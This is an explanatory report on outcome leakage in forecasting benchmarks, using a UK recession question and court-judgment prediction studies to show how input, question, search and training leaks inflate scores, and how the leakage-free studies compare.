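# Outcome leakage in prediction benchmarks and the honest evaluation of AI forecasting

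## What is outcome leakage, and when does a prediction count as one?

A prediction benchmark is a fixed set of cases, such as lawsuits, hospital patients or questions about next year's economy, on which researchers score how well a computer system predicts outcomes. The researchers usually already have the right answers, which they need for scoring. Outcome leakage occurs when the system receives information that arose only with the outcome or after it. The system then scores better than it could have before the event, when a prediction would have been useful.

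Statisticians knew about leakage long before large language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from", and pointed to controversies over public modelling competitions in 2010 and 2011. It is hard to define what is "legitimately" available, but for predictions a date can settle it.

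### Two meanings of "prediction"

In ordinary speech, to predict is to say what will happen before it does, but in machine learning it is to label data that the program has not seen before. Engineers train a program on part of a set of labelled examples, hold back the rest, and count how many of the held-back labels it gets right. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs "predicts" in this sense, although the correct answers are already known.

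Held-back examples are unseen by the program, but the events in them may be ten years old, and whoever described those events may have known how they ended. Court judgments are the best-documented case. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, observed that most systems in that field take the facts from a published judgment and predict a verdict that the same document already states.

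In 2021 Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, proposed "forecasting" for work from texts that existed before the decision and "classifying" for work from texts written after it. On their definition, a program trained on old cases and tested on newer ones is still classifying if the descriptions of the newer cases were written after the ruling. They do not dismiss classification, which may help to show which factors and arguments influence a court, but it is a different and usually easier task.

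So whether a prediction counts as a forecast depends on the age of the input, not the age of the event. A system can forecast something that everyone else already knows about, provided that nothing from after the event has reached it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) call this kind of prediction a "temporally constrained task" in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*.

### Dates, and two kinds of test

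A forecaster must answer as if it were the forecast's *as-of date*, using only information available by then. *Resolution* means both the ruling that settles the question's final answer and the time of that ruling.

Resolving a question is often more than a formality. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the example "will country X enter a recession by Q4 2023?" Suppose the country is the United Kingdom and the as-of date is 1 December 2023. Recession has no official definition, as Morgan (2022) explained in *Uncertainty and the 'r' word*, on the blog of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the British statistics agency. The popular rule is two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, but statisticians revise GDP figures for years. The ONS puts the average revision over three years at 0.2 percentage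 points, up or down, which is enough to turn a small fall into a small rise. A careful question therefore states which figure decides it. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Will the US experience two consecutive quarters of negative real GDP growth* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site, specified which of the American government's three successive estimates would count for each quarter.

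If the first official estimate for the fourth quarter decides the British question, the answer is yes, because the ONS reported in February 2024 that GDP fell 0.3% that quarter after falling 0.1% in the third. That answer might not have held under later estimates. The next one left both falls in place, but an economist quoted in The Independent's *Last year’s recession slightly weaker than first thought, revised data show* still thought that further revisions might undo the recession.

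Researchers can test a forecaster on questions like this in two ways. In a *live test*, they ask the question while it is still open, record the forecast, and score it after the question resolves. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard, but add that it "can last months or years". Developers may have replaced the model by then, so researchers mostly run a *backtest*, in which they take questions whose answers they already know and hold the system to an earlier as-of date. Other names for this are retrodiction, pastcasting and retrospective forecasting. A backtest gives a score the same day, and researchers can repeat it for every new model or small change to an old one.

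When a model is tested on past events, the evaluator has to keep it from knowing the outcomes, which nobody knows yet in a live test. This depends partly on the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its developer says its training data contain nothing. If the cutoff is later than the as-of date, the model may have learned from text that no forecaster could have read at the as-of date.

The test for all of these cases, here and in the rest of the report, is whether a person could have had the input on the as-of date. The test restricts only information, so the person can be as clever and well-read as one likes. A reasoning method invented in 2026 can be used on a question dated 2023, as long as all the information it is applied to existed in 2023. Inputs include the case description, the question itself, any documents the system looks up, and whatever the model learned in training.

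### One question, four leaks

On 1 December 2023, a well-informed person knew that UK GDP had been flat in the third quarter, according to the first estimate that the ONS (2023) had published on 10 November. The next release was due on 22 December, according to the ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2023). In Morningstar's *No economic growth for UK in Q3*, Michael Field, a market strategist at that investment research firm, concluded that "the UK will not enter a technical recession in 2023". This followed from the figures then available, because the year could no longer contain two consecutive quarterly falls unless the ONS revised the third quarter downwards and GDP also fell in the fourth.

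Both things happened. On 22 December the statisticians revised the third-quarter figure from zero to a fall of 0.1%. Wise (2023) reported in *UK economy performs worse than initial estimates in last two quarters* that the revision raised the risk of a recession.

Suppose a researcher builds a backtest in 2025 and adds a table of recent quarterly growth to the question, copied from the current official data. The table stops at the third quarter and contains no mention of a recession, but it includes the 0.1% fall, which is half of the answer. This is *input leakage*: someone wrote or copied the description of the case after the fact. Every number is correct, but the table still fails the test because nobody had the 0.1% figure on 1 December.

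Suppose instead that the table is clean, but that the researcher found the question by reading old newspapers. Newspapers report recessions, but they seldom report that a country kept growing as usual. Questions collected this way will lean towards "yes", and a system that leans the same way will look more perceptive than it is. Selection can also reveal the answer by logic alone. If a backtest from 2025 contains the question "Will the UK enter a recession before 2030?" and the researcher kept only questions with settled answers, the answer must be yes, since nobody could confirm a "no" until 2030. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It is one part of *question leakage*, which covers everything that the choice or wording of questions reveals. Someone on 1 December 2023 could have read the question, but could not have known that it would later be chosen from a set of questions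 with known answers.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, so a backtest needs a search that returns nothing from after the as-of date. *Search leakage* is later information that gets through anyway. A news site may update an article on the November figures without changing the date at the top, or the article may be unchanged while a sidebar links to this week's headlines. Paleka and colleagues describe both faults, and also a less visible one, which is that today's search engines rank old pages partly by what people have since found important. An obscure note from November 2023 about revisions to GDP might come up first because of what happened in December, and that ranking would fail the test even though the note itself would pass.

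The model itself can also be a source of leakage. If its training data run to the middle of 2024, they may well include reports such as The Independent's *UK in recession after bigger-than-expected year-end contraction*, and the system can then answer without a table, a search or any thought about the economy. This is *training leakage*, usually called lookahead bias in finance. Zhang and Stadie stress that it can happen even if the benchmark question never appears in the training data. The events that decide the answer also generate a lot of other text between the as-of date and the training cutoff, such as political speeches about the recession or profit warnings from shops, and a model can pick up the outcome from any of it. Zhang and Stadie count a question as open to this kind of leakage if it resolves after the as-of date but before the cutoff. By this test, the British question is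 open to leakage for a model whose data end in June 2024, but not for one whose data really end in October 2023.

The four routes work independently, so closing three of them does not make a backtest clean.

### How researchers score predictions

Studies of court cases mostly score predicted labels, such as "win" or "loss". *Accuracy* is the share of predicted labels that are correct. It needs to be compared with the *base rate*, the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. Watson and colleagues collected 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, of which the claimant won 39.5% and lost 48.8%, while 11.7% ended in some other way. A program that always answers "loss" would be 48.8% accurate on these claims.

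It is harder to get a high *F1 score* this way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a program's "win" labels that are right, and recall, the share of actual wins that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a program labels 50 cases as wins, 40 of them correctly, and misses 20 other wins, its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/60 = 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "loss" gets an F1 of 0.66 on losses and zero on the other two classes. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.22, which is a fairer measure of how well it predicts than its 48.8% accuracy.

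Forecasters of world events usually give probabilities. We can compute accuracy by counting every forecast of 50% or more as a "yes", but this treats 51% and 99% the same. The *Brier score*, which distinguishes them, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

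| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The 0.25 in the top row is the Brier score of someone who answers 50% to everything, since they are off by 0.5 whatever the outcome, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. A forecaster with an average Brier score above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. The bottom row shows that the Brier penalty for a confident mistake stops at 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

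A forecaster who knows only the base rate can beat 0.25. Paleka and colleagues give *b*(1 − *b*) as the expected Brier score for always forecasting a correct base rate *b*. That score is 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.239 at the tribunals' 39.5%, and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. The last score would look very good to anyone who did not know how rare the events were.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if events given about that probability happen about 70 times out of 100. If they happen only 50 times out of 100, the forecaster is overconfident at that level.

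Since some questions are harder than others, many studies compare the system with a crowd forecast, which is a probability combined from many human forecasters or taken from a prediction market. The system's *improvement over the crowd* is the crowd's Brier score minus its own, so a positive number means the system did better. If the crowd gives 60%, the system gives 80% and the event happens, the improvement is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the improvement is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

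The same subtraction measures the size of leakage. Zhang and Stadie define *inflation*, for training leakage, as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error the model would have made on legitimate information alone, and the definition also works for the other routes. The British recession question illustrates this, with invented forecasts. On 1 December the crowd gives a recession 25%, for a Brier score of 0.56. Using only legitimate information, the system gives it 20% and scores 0.64, slightly worse than the crowd. With the leaked table, the system gives it 60% and scores 0.16. The inflation on this question is 0.48, but a real backtest would show only the system's 0.16. The system would therefore appear to beat the crowd by 0.40, when without the leak it would have been 0.08 worse.

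## Do court-judgment prediction systems predict judgments?

Court-judgment prediction systems mostly do not predict judgments, because of input leakage. Courts are a good place to study this leakage because researchers have run the same systems on case descriptions written before and after the decision.

### The usual design

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) presented what they called the first systematic study of predicting that court's rulings from text alone. The court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They collected 584 cases under three articles of the Convention, covering torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

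A Strasbourg judgment describes the procedure, then the facts (the circumstances of the case and the relevant domestic law), then the legal arguments, and ends with the "operative provisions", which announce the ruling. Aletras and colleagues removed the operative provisions and used the remaining text as input and the ruling as the label. Their program counted phrases of one to four words and grouped similar phrases into topics. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting items into two classes, gave each phrase or topic a weight for or against "violation" and added up the weights. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until every case had been tested once.

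The program was right 79% of the time when it used the circumstances and the topics together. The circumstances alone gave about 76%, and the legal arguments only 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this, with several caveats, as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But a leak would produce the same pattern. If a court words the facts to fit its ruling, that wording will predict the ruling whether or not the facts influenced the judges.

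Aletras and colleagues had no access to the parties' applications and briefs, so they used the judgments as what they called a "crude" proxy. They acknowledged that the court's wording of the facts "may be tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". According to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, the input also included some of the court's own arguments, with references to the outcome. A later model without this fault averaged 75%, but it covered nine articles instead of three, so we can't use the difference to measure how much the fault affected the earlier result.

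Other researchers soon reported much higher scores. Medvedeva and McBride cite 99% accuracy for French courts in 2017 and 98% for the Strasbourg court in 2022, and note that many papers report more than 90%. Sulea and colleagues, who reported the 99% figure, wrote that their input simulates what a lawyer knows before entering court. In its review of their system, *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, the Brussels research project COHUBICOL objected that a real prediction would start from briefs, evidence and argument, which are very different from the text of a judgment.

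### How the facts get into a judgment

Deleting the verdict from a judgment and keeping the facts is not enough to prevent outcome leakage, because nobody has the facts in the form the judgment gives them before the court rules. As Medvedeva and McBride explain, each side tells its own version and revises it in response to the other's, and witnesses may say something new at the hearing. If the versions still conflict, the judge has to choose, and the judgment then reports the chosen version as what happened.

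*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese case in which a landlord sued a restaurant owner for 142,082 yuan in rent, fees and penalties. The tenant produced a closure application and a chat record to show that the restaurant had left by 31 May 2023. The landlord produced evidence that it was still there on 7 July. The judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed the rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. A lawyer predicting this ruling would have had to guess which account the judge would believe, but a program given the judge's findings would not.

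Judges also leave out facts. They report those that bear on the legal rules they consider relevant, so a fact's inclusion hints at what mattered to the decision. If a judge spends a paragraph on the day a letter arrived, a reader can guess that a missed deadline mattered, although the parties may have spent most of their time arguing about something else.

Finally, the judge usually writes the summary knowing the ruling, in a document meant to justify it. Medvedeva and McBride quote Tippett and colleagues, who in 2021 described the facts in judgments as selective summaries "tailored for consistency with the decision". Pasquale and Cashwell raised the problem in 2018 in a critique of the Strasbourg study.

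Aletras and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the Strasbourg court does little fact-finding of its own, mostly adopting the account of national courts that have already dismissed the complaint. They added that the court has to appear impartial, so it is unlikely to omit crucial events, and that the parties seldom dispute the facts by that stage, only whether they amount to a violation. These are good reasons to think that a Strasbourg judgment settles fewer disputed facts than the judgment in the lease case did. They are weaker against the problem of selection, because two accurate and impartial summaries can still include different facts, and a program that learns from many cases can exploit a slight bias in what is included.

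In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) accepted that the facts may contain clues to the verdict but wrote that "this has not been proven". They had 41 final-year students, 30 of them in law, read the facts sections of Strasbourg judgments on the right to a fair trial and guess the outcome. The students were right 51% of the time, less than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "violation". Those who had studied the European Convention on Human Rights or worked on such cases were right 48% of the time.

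Any clues in these texts are therefore not obvious to a human reader, but a program may still be able to use them. The students saw only eight solved cases, all of them halfway through the experiment, while a program typically trains on hundreds or thousands and can use a phrase that is only slightly more common before one verdict than before the other. The students' result also helps identify the kind of leak. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, rightly call the fault data leakage, but they describe the input as judgment text that includes the verdict. This is too simple for most of these systems, because their designers removed the verdict but left whatever traces it had made on the rest of the text.

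### Three tasks with one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) proposed separate names for three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction. The tasks are easiest to tell apart in a single case, such as Arki against Hungary. In June 2014 the Strasbourg court sent the Hungarian government a summary of the complaint and asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment.

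*Outcome identification* means finding the verdict in the full text of the eventual judgment, which a keyword search can often do. *Outcome-based categorisation* means sorting judgments by verdict after removing the passages that state it, so a program would receive the judgment's account of the prison and have to label the case "violation" or "no violation". *Outcome forecasting* would start from the summary of June 2014. The 2016 study was meant as categorisation, but it came closer to identification wherever the court's remarks about the outcome remained in the input.

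Medvedeva and McBride checked how much of the field was forecasting by collecting 171 papers in English, published between 2014 and August 2023, whose authors claimed to predict court decisions. They read each paper's description of its data to see whether the input would have been available before the judgment. It would have been in 12 papers (7%), only seven of which used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private, so outsiders could not check.

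Some papers were hard to classify. In their work on construction disputes, Bagherian-Marandi and colleagues gave their program the value of the claim. It is unclear from the paper whether this was the sum the claimant first asked for, which would be a legitimate input, or the sum established during the proceedings, which would not. Collenette and colleagues built a decision tree for fair-trial cases that needed no judgment text. The user answers questions about the case and the tree returns a verdict, but only a judge can settle some of the questions with authority. Medvedeva and McBride did not count this as forecasting either, since the user has to supply part of the decision.

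Their count relies on what authors wrote about their own data, and it misses work in other languages, which may matter because 78 of the 171 papers dealt with Chinese courts. Medvedeva co-wrote the proposal for the three names and the main experiment on the subject, so those two sources are not independent. Still, the criterion is simple, the two authors published their list, and even if they wrongly excluded 12 papers, the correct share would be only 14%.

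### The same cases, before and after

The best evidence that it matters when the text was written comes from Medvedeva and colleagues, who used the Strasbourg court's "communicated cases". When the court wants a government to respond to a complaint, as it does for some 15 to 20% of applications, it sends the government its questions and a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them. The court publishes these documents, often years before it rules. The Arki document is one of them.

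Medvedeva and colleagues matched these documents to the later rulings by application number. They used three programs, an SVM and two neural networks. One network, H-BERT, reads a case fact by fact and combines the results. The other, LEGAL-BERT, had already been trained on legal text. The researchers trained each program twice, once on the communicated documents and once on the facts sections of the final judgments. They tested both versions on the same cases, which always came from a later year than the training cases. A case counted as a violation if the court found that the state had violated at least one article. The scores are macro-F1.

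| Year of ruling | SVM, judgment facts | SVM, earlier document | H-BERT, judgment facts | H-BERT, earlier document | LEGAL-BERT, judgment facts | LEGAL-BERT, earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
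| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Medvedeva and McBride's survey gives only H-BERT's 2019 scores, 0.92 and 0.64. Those figures are correct, but the judgment text's advantage was unusually large that year. In the three previous years, H-BERT's gap was between 0.16 and 0.18, and the SVM's gap never exceeded 0.14. These are still large differences, and all three programs did better on the judgment facts in every year from 2016 to 2019.

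In 2020 the advantage of using judgment facts disappeared. Scores on them fell sharply, with H-BERT recognising only 38% of the violations, while scores on earlier documents hardly changed. Medvedeva and colleagues checked for changes in text length, vocabulary, the mix of countries and the court's policies, but none explained the drop. They call the year an anomaly. It may be, but it is one year out of five, so the size of the gap can't be assumed to be constant.

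### How much of the gap is leakage?

Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy gap between predictions from the facts in judgments and predictions from communicated documents. A communicated document gives the applicant's side, while the facts in the judgment also include the government's reply and whatever the court found in its investigation. Much of that material existed before the ruling. A lawyer forecasting the case the day before the judgment could have used it without any leak, and would presumably have done better than someone who had only the complaint.

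The scores show some signs of this one-sidedness. With the earlier documents from the 2019 test, the SVM's F1 was 0.73 on violations and only 0.57 on non-violations, as one might expect when the input leaves out the government's case. With the facts from the judgments, it did about equally well on both, at 0.79 and 0.80.

Information from a later stage of a proceeding can improve predictions a lot, even if no one has decided anything yet. Medvedeva and colleagues mention an experiment by Branting and colleagues that tried to predict whether misconduct complaints against American attorneys would be investigated or closed. Using the text of the complaint gave an F1 of at most 0.52. Adding codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. The improvement is legitimate if the staff chose the codes before anyone had settled what to do with the complaint, but it is partly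 a leak if they chose them with a decision in mind. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

Medvedeva and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that the judgment facts are longer (about 2,000 words against 1,800). They cut text from the middle of the judgment facts until the lengths matched and ran the SVM again. It scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, much as before. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. But a shortened summary can still include the government's side, so the test rules out length as the explanation but doesn't remove the difference in content.

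Other results in the same study support their conclusion better. The phrases the SVM relied on most averaged 2.5 words for judgment facts and 1.4 words for the earlier documents, as one would expect if it had learned the court's stock wording. The neural networks beat the SVM on judgment facts in every year but 2020, yet had hardly any advantage on the earlier documents, where LEGAL-BERT was never better than the SVM. This is not decisive, because extra legitimate information might also favour the stronger programs. Either way, a ranking of programs on judgment text is a poor guide to which would forecast best.

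A cleaner experiment would compare a program's predictions from both sides' submissions, as they stood just before the ruling, with its predictions from the facts in the judgment. Until someone does this for Strasbourg, the gap in the table is best read as leakage plus an unknown amount of information that was legitimately available before the ruling. The court's questions, which were included only with the earlier documents, may slightly narrow the gap, since they hint at how the court sees the complaint.

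### What classification is good for

Defenders of categorising finished judgments propose some uses that don't depend on foresight. Aletras and colleagues could inspect the weights in their program, which matched patterns lawyers already knew from the court's case law. Topics about long prison sentences counted against a violation of the ban on degrading treatment, and topics about states that failed to enforce their own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of the right to a fair trial. A tool that finds such patterns in thousands of judgments could be useful to a scholar even though the outcomes are already known. Simply identifying outcomes also saves work. Liu and colleagues, for example, used simple text patterns to extract the rulings from their Chinese judgments.

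Mumford and colleagues give another reason for using judgment text to compare people with machines. If the case description is complete, a reader's mistakes are more likely to come from poor judgment than from missing information.

Other proposed uses are forecasting, even though they sound like classification. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the court might use such a system to find likely violations among its incoming applications and deal with those first. This would be valuable for a court with tens of thousands of applications a year, but it is forecasting because there is no judgment yet to take the facts from. ADELE, an academic tool for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases, is also used for forecasting when people enter their own claims on its website to get a prediction. Medvedeva and McBride point out that its makers neither trained nor tested it on text of that kind.

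### Predicting the facts first

Liu and colleagues accept the criticism and try to work around it. Programs do better with a judge's findings, but litigants don't have these, so they propose that a program first predict the findings, a task they call legal fact prediction. A first system *f* takes the plaintiff's claims *C* and the list of evidence *Z* and predicts the facts, *f*(*C*, *Z*). A second system *g* then uses the claims and the predicted facts to predict the ruling, *g*(*C*, *f*(*C*, *Z*)). In the experiments, the second system also received the evidence itself.

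LFPBench is a benchmark built from 657 Chinese civil cases with 1,630 separate claims. For each claim, a program has to predict whether the court supported it fully, supported it partly or rejected it. Always answering "fully supported", the most common outcome, would be right 38.7% of the time. Four general-purpose language models averaged 46.7% when they worked directly from the evidence, 48.2% when they had predicted facts and 50.5% when they had the judge's findings. The best of the four were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

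Liu and colleagues say this recovers 38.5% of the lost accuracy, which is correct but makes a gain of 1.44 points out of 3.74 sound larger than it is. Two smaller models with special legal training got worse when they had to predict the facts first, falling from 33.2% to 29.5% on average. Predicting the facts first is sensible because it follows the order in which a court works, but a gain of about 1.5 points is little support for it.

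The judge's findings helped surprisingly little. Even with them, no model reached 57%. The general models gained 2.3 points from the findings where both sides had submitted evidence and 5.9 points where the defendant had submitted none, although one would expect the findings to matter most in a contested case. The findings may have helped so little because the general models, unlike the Strasbourg programs, had not been trained on thousands of judgments from the same courts and so had never learned which phrases go with which ruling.

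The evidence may have leaked too. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract their evidence lists from the published judgments rather than from court files, and they dropped cases in which the judgment described the evidence too vaguely. Their models therefore received the judge's account of the evidence, written with the ruling, which could make the step from evidence to findings look smaller than it is for a litigant.

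Liu and colleagues knew about the leak, since they cite Medvedeva and McBride's survey and set out to fix the problem it describes, but they used the data that was available. They were still trying new models on LFPBench in 2025. Courts in many countries put their judgments online but often provide the parties' filings only on paper, only for the higher courts, or only for a fee. The large benchmarks that the survey found unsuitable also come from published judgments. They include CAIL2018, with more than two million Chinese cases, and the Strasbourg cases in LexGLUE, a widely used collection of legal tests. In 2026 Watson and colleagues were still writing about shortcuts in predicting the judgments of British employment tribunals.

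## How well can court decisions be forecast without the leak?

To avoid leakage when forecasting rulings from court records, researchers can remove the words in a judgment that hint at the ruling, or replace the judgment with documents that existed before the ruling. Removing words is easier, but researchers can only remove the hints they recognise.

### Cleaning the judgments

British employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, and a single judgment often decides several claims, such as one for unfair dismissal and another for unpaid wages. Watson and colleagues drew their 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and trained programs to predict whether each claim would end in a win, a loss or something else, such as an order to submit more evidence. For each claim, the programs received a short label, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of about 80 words describing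 the facts of the case. Language models had written both from the published judgment, with instructions meant to keep the outcome out of the summaries.

The instructions didn't fully work. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law read the 1,128 claims in the test set, two students to a claim. In 289 claims (25.6%), at least one student found a hint of the outcome. All but one of the standard programs scored higher on those claims than on the rest. The exception counted only single words, so it could not use a phrase like "was unfairly dismissed", whose words reveal little when separated.

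Watson and colleagues then looked for the hints in the best program whose workings they could inspect, which gave a weight to each of 5,000 common three-word phrases. They used the language model DeepSeek to pick out 200 phrases that might disclose the result, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They ran the program on those phrases alone, then removed them from only the test data, and finally trained a new version without them. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

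| What the program had to work with | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, but with the 200 masked in the test | 60.85 |
| Trained without the 200 | 61.62 |
| For comparison: law PhD students reading the same texts | about 51 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the students. Yet removing them from the test lowered the program's score by only 1.42 points, and training the program without them recovered more than half of that loss. Watson and colleagues conclude that programs rely on shortcuts when they are available but still find useful information without them. They therefore think researchers can keep using judgments, as long as they audit them for leaks.

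The scores fit that conclusion, but they would be much the same if the masking had missed most of the leak. The other 4,800 phrases made up almost completely for the loss of the 200. They may contain legitimate information about the dispute, or they may contain the same hints in other words, since a tribunal can describe a rejected claim in many ways besides "claimant failed to".

The list of 200 phrases is also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked a sample of 30 and agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list rich in revealing phrases, not a perfect one. That is a fair defence of the experiment that used only the 200 phrases, but the one that trained without them needs a nearly complete list to show that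 a program can do without leaks.

Some phrases on the list may not be leaks. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" pushed the program strongly towards "win". British lawyers call a claim for unpaid wages "unauthorised deduction from wages", and a worker could write that on the form that opens the case. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is legitimate evidence, and part of the score of 56.07 is legitimate too.

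Even if the list of masked phrases were perfect, the text would still contain the judge's findings instead of the disputed allegations, and it would still lack the facts that the judge left out.

The students' score of 51 doesn't settle the question either. They read the same summaries as the programs but had not first studied 32,030 claims with known outcomes. When asked to predict the outcomes itself, DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five, although its training data may have included some of these public rulings. The phrase-counting program may have done better because it had learned how tribunals write. Running it on the forms in which workers state their claims and employers respond would test this directly, but researchers mostly cannot get those forms.

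So some useful information probably does survive the cleaning, but nobody knows how much of the 61.62 it accounts for.

### Using only earlier documents

American courts make the other remedy possible on a large scale because they keep electronic records of what the parties file as well as what the judges decide. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 102,721 civil cases, containing 835,190 filings and court orders, that began between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 states. A program made one forecast at each document of whether the case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement.

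The program worked much as a litigator does. A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who was suing whom, what they wanted and which motions were pending. Another model turned the text into numbers, with similar numbers for similar documents, so the program could find the 10, 50 or 1,000 earlier cases most like the present one and check how often the plaintiffs had won. It combined this information with the records of the judge and the law firms, using a standard method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

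Lera and colleagues had three rules for keeping out later information:

- The program never saw the filing that recorded the outcome, or anything filed on or after the same day.
- It compared a case only with cases that had ended before this one began, and it calculated the records of judges and law firms from such cases too.
- It learned from the 80% of cases that began earliest, and the researchers tested it on the 20% that began latest.

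The rule about similar cases is stricter than necessary, since a lawyer in the middle of a lawsuit can read about one that ended last week. The rule about training is slightly too loose because it sorts cases by when they began. A lawsuit that began just in time to be a training case may have ended years later, after the date of many test forecasts, so nobody making those forecasts could have learned from its outcome. The program might pick up a general trend this way, such as a rise in settlements, but not the result of any particular test case, so the inflation is probably small.

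The forecasts were right for 61% of the test documents, while always answering "settlement", the most common outcome, would have been right for 45%. Most of this advantage came from simple facts such as the court, the area of law, the kinds of parties and the stage of the case. A version given only these facts was right 58% of the time. Adding the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and lawyers raised accuracy by three points.

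The program was much more reliable when it gave one outcome a probability above 90%. At that level, it was right for 97% of documents when it predicted a plaintiff's win and 95% when it predicted a loss, but it made forecasts this confident for only about one document in twenty. Some of them may come from lawsuits that were nearly over, since the program had access to earlier rulings on motions. Lera and colleagues also suggest that in many clear cases one side never seriously contests the claim. None of this is leakage, because anyone could have read the same record on the same day. But we can't infer much from the 95 to 97% accuracy about the disputes in which people most need a forecast. For the most uncertain documents, the full program did no better than the simple version.

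The 61% is calculated over documents, not cases, so a long lawsuit counts for more than a short one. The test cases averaged seven documents each. Lera and colleagues found that long lawsuits are harder to predict from the start, so accuracy per case may be higher. The labels also contain errors. If the parties settled but the court record showed only a dismissal, the researchers counted a loss for the plaintiff, and a program that correctly forecast a settlement would have been marked wrong.

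The sample may also make the program look better than it is, because it includes only lawsuits with a recorded ending. The most recent lawsuits were therefore included only if they ended quickly, and quick cases are easier to predict. A lawyer at the start of a case could not have known that it would end quickly.

Among lawsuits of the same length, forecasts did not become more certain as the case went on and the parties revealed more. If the same is true in Strasbourg, more of the gap between early and late descriptions of the same cases comes from leakage and less from legitimate new information. This is only weak evidence, because a forecast can become more accurate without becoming more certain, and because the courts and programs are so different.

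### The US Supreme Court

Most of the older work on forecasting courts concerns the US Supreme Court. The Court now decides about 50 to 60 argued cases in each term, which starts in October and is named for the year in which it starts. In most of these cases, nine justices vote on whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. The parties' briefs and the transcripts of oral argument are public before the ruling, so researchers have plenty of material to forecast from, but few cases to test their forecasts on.

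In one of the best-known early studies, a live test during the 2002 term, Ruger and colleagues compared a simple algorithm with 83 law professors and appellate lawyers (Stiglitz, 2026, *The Predictable Court*). The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as its area of law and the lower court it came from. The experts made their predictions before oral argument, and only for cases in their own fields. The algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of about 75% of cases, compared with about 59% for the experts, or 66% when each case was decided by a majority vote among them. The algorithm and the experts did about equally well at predicting individual justices' votes, at 67 to 68%.

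Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, the program learned only from earlier terms. It correctly predicted about 70.2% of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. A rule that repeated the most common outcome of the previous ten terms was right on 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes. The program beat this rule even though Katz and colleagues chose ten terms with hindsight, because that number worked best over the whole period. After John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, however, the program's accuracy fell relative to both this rule and the simpler one of always answering "reverse".

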